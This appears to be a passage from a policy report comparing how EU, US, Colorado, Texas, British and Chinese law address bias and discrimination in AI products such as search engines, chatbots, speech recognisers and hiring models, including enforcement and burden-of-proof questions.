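These last two conditions protect the people in the data but make bias harder to check. An outside auditor could not get the data under this exception and would have to rely on the company's own results. If the company deletes the data after correcting the bias, it may have no data for testing the next version. Recordings from volunteers who have consented to outside access and repeated use avoid both problems.

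Supporters of the wider exception argue that companies cannot correct a disparity they are not allowed to measure. Critics worry that companies will use the search for bias as an excuse to collect data that could be used to discriminate. The European Disability Forum lists the change among the regulation's problems (EDF, 2026). The EU's data protection authorities took a middle position and wanted the exception limited to clearly defined cases where the data were strictly necessary (Mondaq, 2026). The final text requires strict necessity and limits the exception to biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination.

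### Search engines and the Digital Services Act

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, applies most strictly to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which include Google Search, Bing, YouTube and Facebook. Its strictest rules could also apply to chatbots that search the web. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU.

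These companies must assess every year how their services, including their algorithms, could harm the fundamental rights named in the act, such as non-discrimination. They must then take reasonable measures against the risks, pay for an independent audit and publish reports. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. Under the 2026 regulation, these assessments are also the starting point for checking AI built into a large search engine, such as written answers above the links.

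This duty to assess discrimination is the closest European law comes to regulating stereotyped search results. Unlike discrimination law, it applies even if nobody was refused anything. But a company can meet it without publishing figures such as the share of women in its image results. The first assessments came out in late 2024. In March 2025, a coalition of civil society groups complained that they focused on what users post, covered too little of the risk from the design of the services, and included too little data to check the companies' conclusions. An assessment that treats discrimination mainly as hateful posts would miss most of the disparities that audits of search have found.

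Supporters value the act because it forces companies to examine systems that outsiders cannot inspect. The US government has attacked it as censorship of American companies. That complaint has some merit because the act's notion of "systemic risk" is vague, and a company that fears a fine may remove more lawful content than it needs to.

### American consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries, so it can address products that civil rights law does not cover. In 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. In 2024 the FTC acted against IntelliVision, whose face recognition was used in home security systems, for advertising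 it as free of gender and racial bias without enough evidence.

The second case suggests a limit, because a company that promises equal performance may have to prove it and can reduce its legal risk by promising nothing. A speech recogniser that fails some customers could still be unfair, but the FTC would have to show a substantial injury that customers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits.

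### The 2025 orders

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules as far as the law allows. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints about employers, then told its staff to close cases that relied only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact by organisations that receive its funding.

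The administration argues that such rules treat unequal results as proof of discrimination and push employers to favour people by race to avoid lawsuits. Defenders reply that the rules remove barriers that serve no purpose, and that employers can keep any requirement the job needs. Their case is particularly strong for machine learning, because a model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. An order cannot repeal an act of Congress, so workers can still sue over disparate impact themselves, but without the help of the agency's investigators.

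A second order, issued in July 2025 on what it called "woke AI", requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It treats manipulating how a model's output represents race or sex as a breach of neutrality, and its examples include Gemini's images of racially diverse popes and founding fathers. Guidance from December 2025 lets sellers show compliance largely through documents such as model cards.

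Supporters of the order want officials to get accurate answers, and a government may choose what it buys. Critics object that "neutral" has no agreed meaning, as tests of chatbots' political slant show, and that companies may change the models they sell to everyone in order to keep federal contracts. The order does not directly bind consumer products, but a company that sells the same image generator to agencies and the public now has a reason not to correct stereotypes, even where doing so would make its pictures reflect the actual workforce more closely.

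### Colorado's law, before and after

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law on bias in AI. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by their systems that helped decide matters such as jobs, loans and housing. The law never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement.

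*Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) describes Colorado's new law as a shift from preventing discrimination to transparency. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) says the law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers, and will apply from 1 January 2027 unless xAI's challenge delays it. As introduced, *SB26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) left enforcement to the attorney general, who would have to give a company 60 days to correct a violation if it could be corrected. The bill gave individuals no new right to sue, but set out how to divide fault between developers and users of a system in suits under existing discrimination law.

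Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) gives the supporters' view that people refused a job or a home by an automated system deserve to know the criteria and correct mistakes, without too great a burden on business. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, objects that the new law drops many important safety and testing requirements. An explanation helps someone whose file contains an error, but it helps less when the file is correct and the model scores people like them too low, because finding that problem requires comparing groups.

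Texas has a narrower law, in force since January 2026. It bans developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate illegally, and provides that a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent. Most of the bias that audits have found in consumer products would therefore be lawful under it.

### Can Washington override the states?

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and told the FTC to explain how federal law limits them. In a draft statement in July, the FTC (2026) argued that Colorado's original law appeared to force companies to alter their models' output for ideological reasons, and that federal rules override such a law where the two conflict.

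This argument depends on a model's unaltered output being accurate, which it sometimes is. Pictures of a mostly male profession do become less accurate if they show equal numbers of men and women. But if a hiring model learned from managers who undervalued women, its low scores for women are errors, and raising them makes the model more accurate.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital-rights group, opposed the statement for other reasons. It argued that the statement would violate free speech by making the FTC a judge of which AI answers are accurate, and that the agency cannot override state laws that Congress has left in place. EPIC also disputes the agency's authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), which still described the statement as a proposal at the end of November.

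Congress could override state laws but has not done so. A House draft reported in June would have overridden them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), as would a Senate draft reported in September, though without the same stated term (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By 4 December, however, Hashim, Irwin and Ford had counted three serious bills on the most advanced models, none of which would displace stronger state laws (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

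Businesses that favour a single national rule do not want to follow fifty different ones. Defenders of state rules answer that removing them before Congress has passed its own would leave consumers with neither. These bills matter less for bias than the debate suggests. According to Broadband Breakfast, the House bill as introduced would have restricted state rules on developers' risk reports, audits and incident reports but kept general laws and rules for those who use AI, so state bans on discrimination would mostly have remained in force.

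### Britain and China

Britain has no general AI law, but its Equality Act 2010 bans direct and indirect discrimination in services to the public. Service providers must also anticipate disabled people's needs and make reasonable adjustments for them. A bank that answers its phones with a speech recogniser could break this duty if customers with dysarthria had no other way to get through. But individuals usually have to bring the case themselves, although the Equality and Human Rights Commission can support them.

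China regulates consumer AI products directly. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to take effective measures against discrimination by ethnicity, belief, region, sex, age, occupation or health when choosing training data and running the service. A 2022 regulation bans companies from using algorithms to charge consumers unreasonably different prices based on their habits. These rules cover more of what chatbots and shopping services do than European or American law does. However, the rules on generative AI also require content to uphold "core socialist values", so the state uses them for censorship as well.

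| Law | Who is covered | What they must do | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Makers of listed systems, such as recruitment tools | Check data for bias and correct it, from December 2027 | National authorities or the AI Office |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with 45 million EU users | Assess and reduce risks, including discrimination, every year | Mainly the European Commission |
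| US civil rights laws | Mainly employers, landlords and lenders | Avoid disparate treatment and, in some areas, disparate impact | Agencies and private lawsuits |
| US consumer protection law | Most businesses | Avoid unfair practices and false claims | FTC |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Makers and users of tools for important decisions | Inform consumers and keep records, from January 2027 | State attorney general |
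| British Equality Act | Employers and service providers | Avoid discrimination and adjust for disabled people | Courts, with support from the equality commission |
| Chinese rules on generative AI | Services offered to the public | Prevent discrimination in training and use | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies |

### Proving a case

European law makes discrimination easier to prove by shifting the burden of proof. Once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the company must prove that there was none. But the claimant still has to find those facts. In 2012 the EU's highest court held that a rejected job applicant had no right to learn whom the employer had hired, although a court could count the employer's silence against it.

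Claimants may not need to know how a system works. In 2017 the British Supreme Court considered a promotion test that older candidates and those from ethnic minorities passed less often, for reasons nobody could identify. It ruled that claimants did not have to explain the gap, only to show that it existed and had affected them. The employer could still try to justify the test. The same reasoning would fit a model whose makers cannot explain its output, but claimants would need results for many people, which usually requires an audit.

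The AI Act gives public equality bodies access to the documentation it requires from companies. Under the 2026 regulation, these bodies send their requests to the authority that supervises the product, and that authority must obtain the documents from the company if necessary. The change is meant to improve cooperation, and the bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to ask companies directly. EDF objects to this change too. A slow supervisor could delay an investigation. A more basic problem is that the act does not require the makers of most assistants and search engines to test for bias or keep a record of the results.
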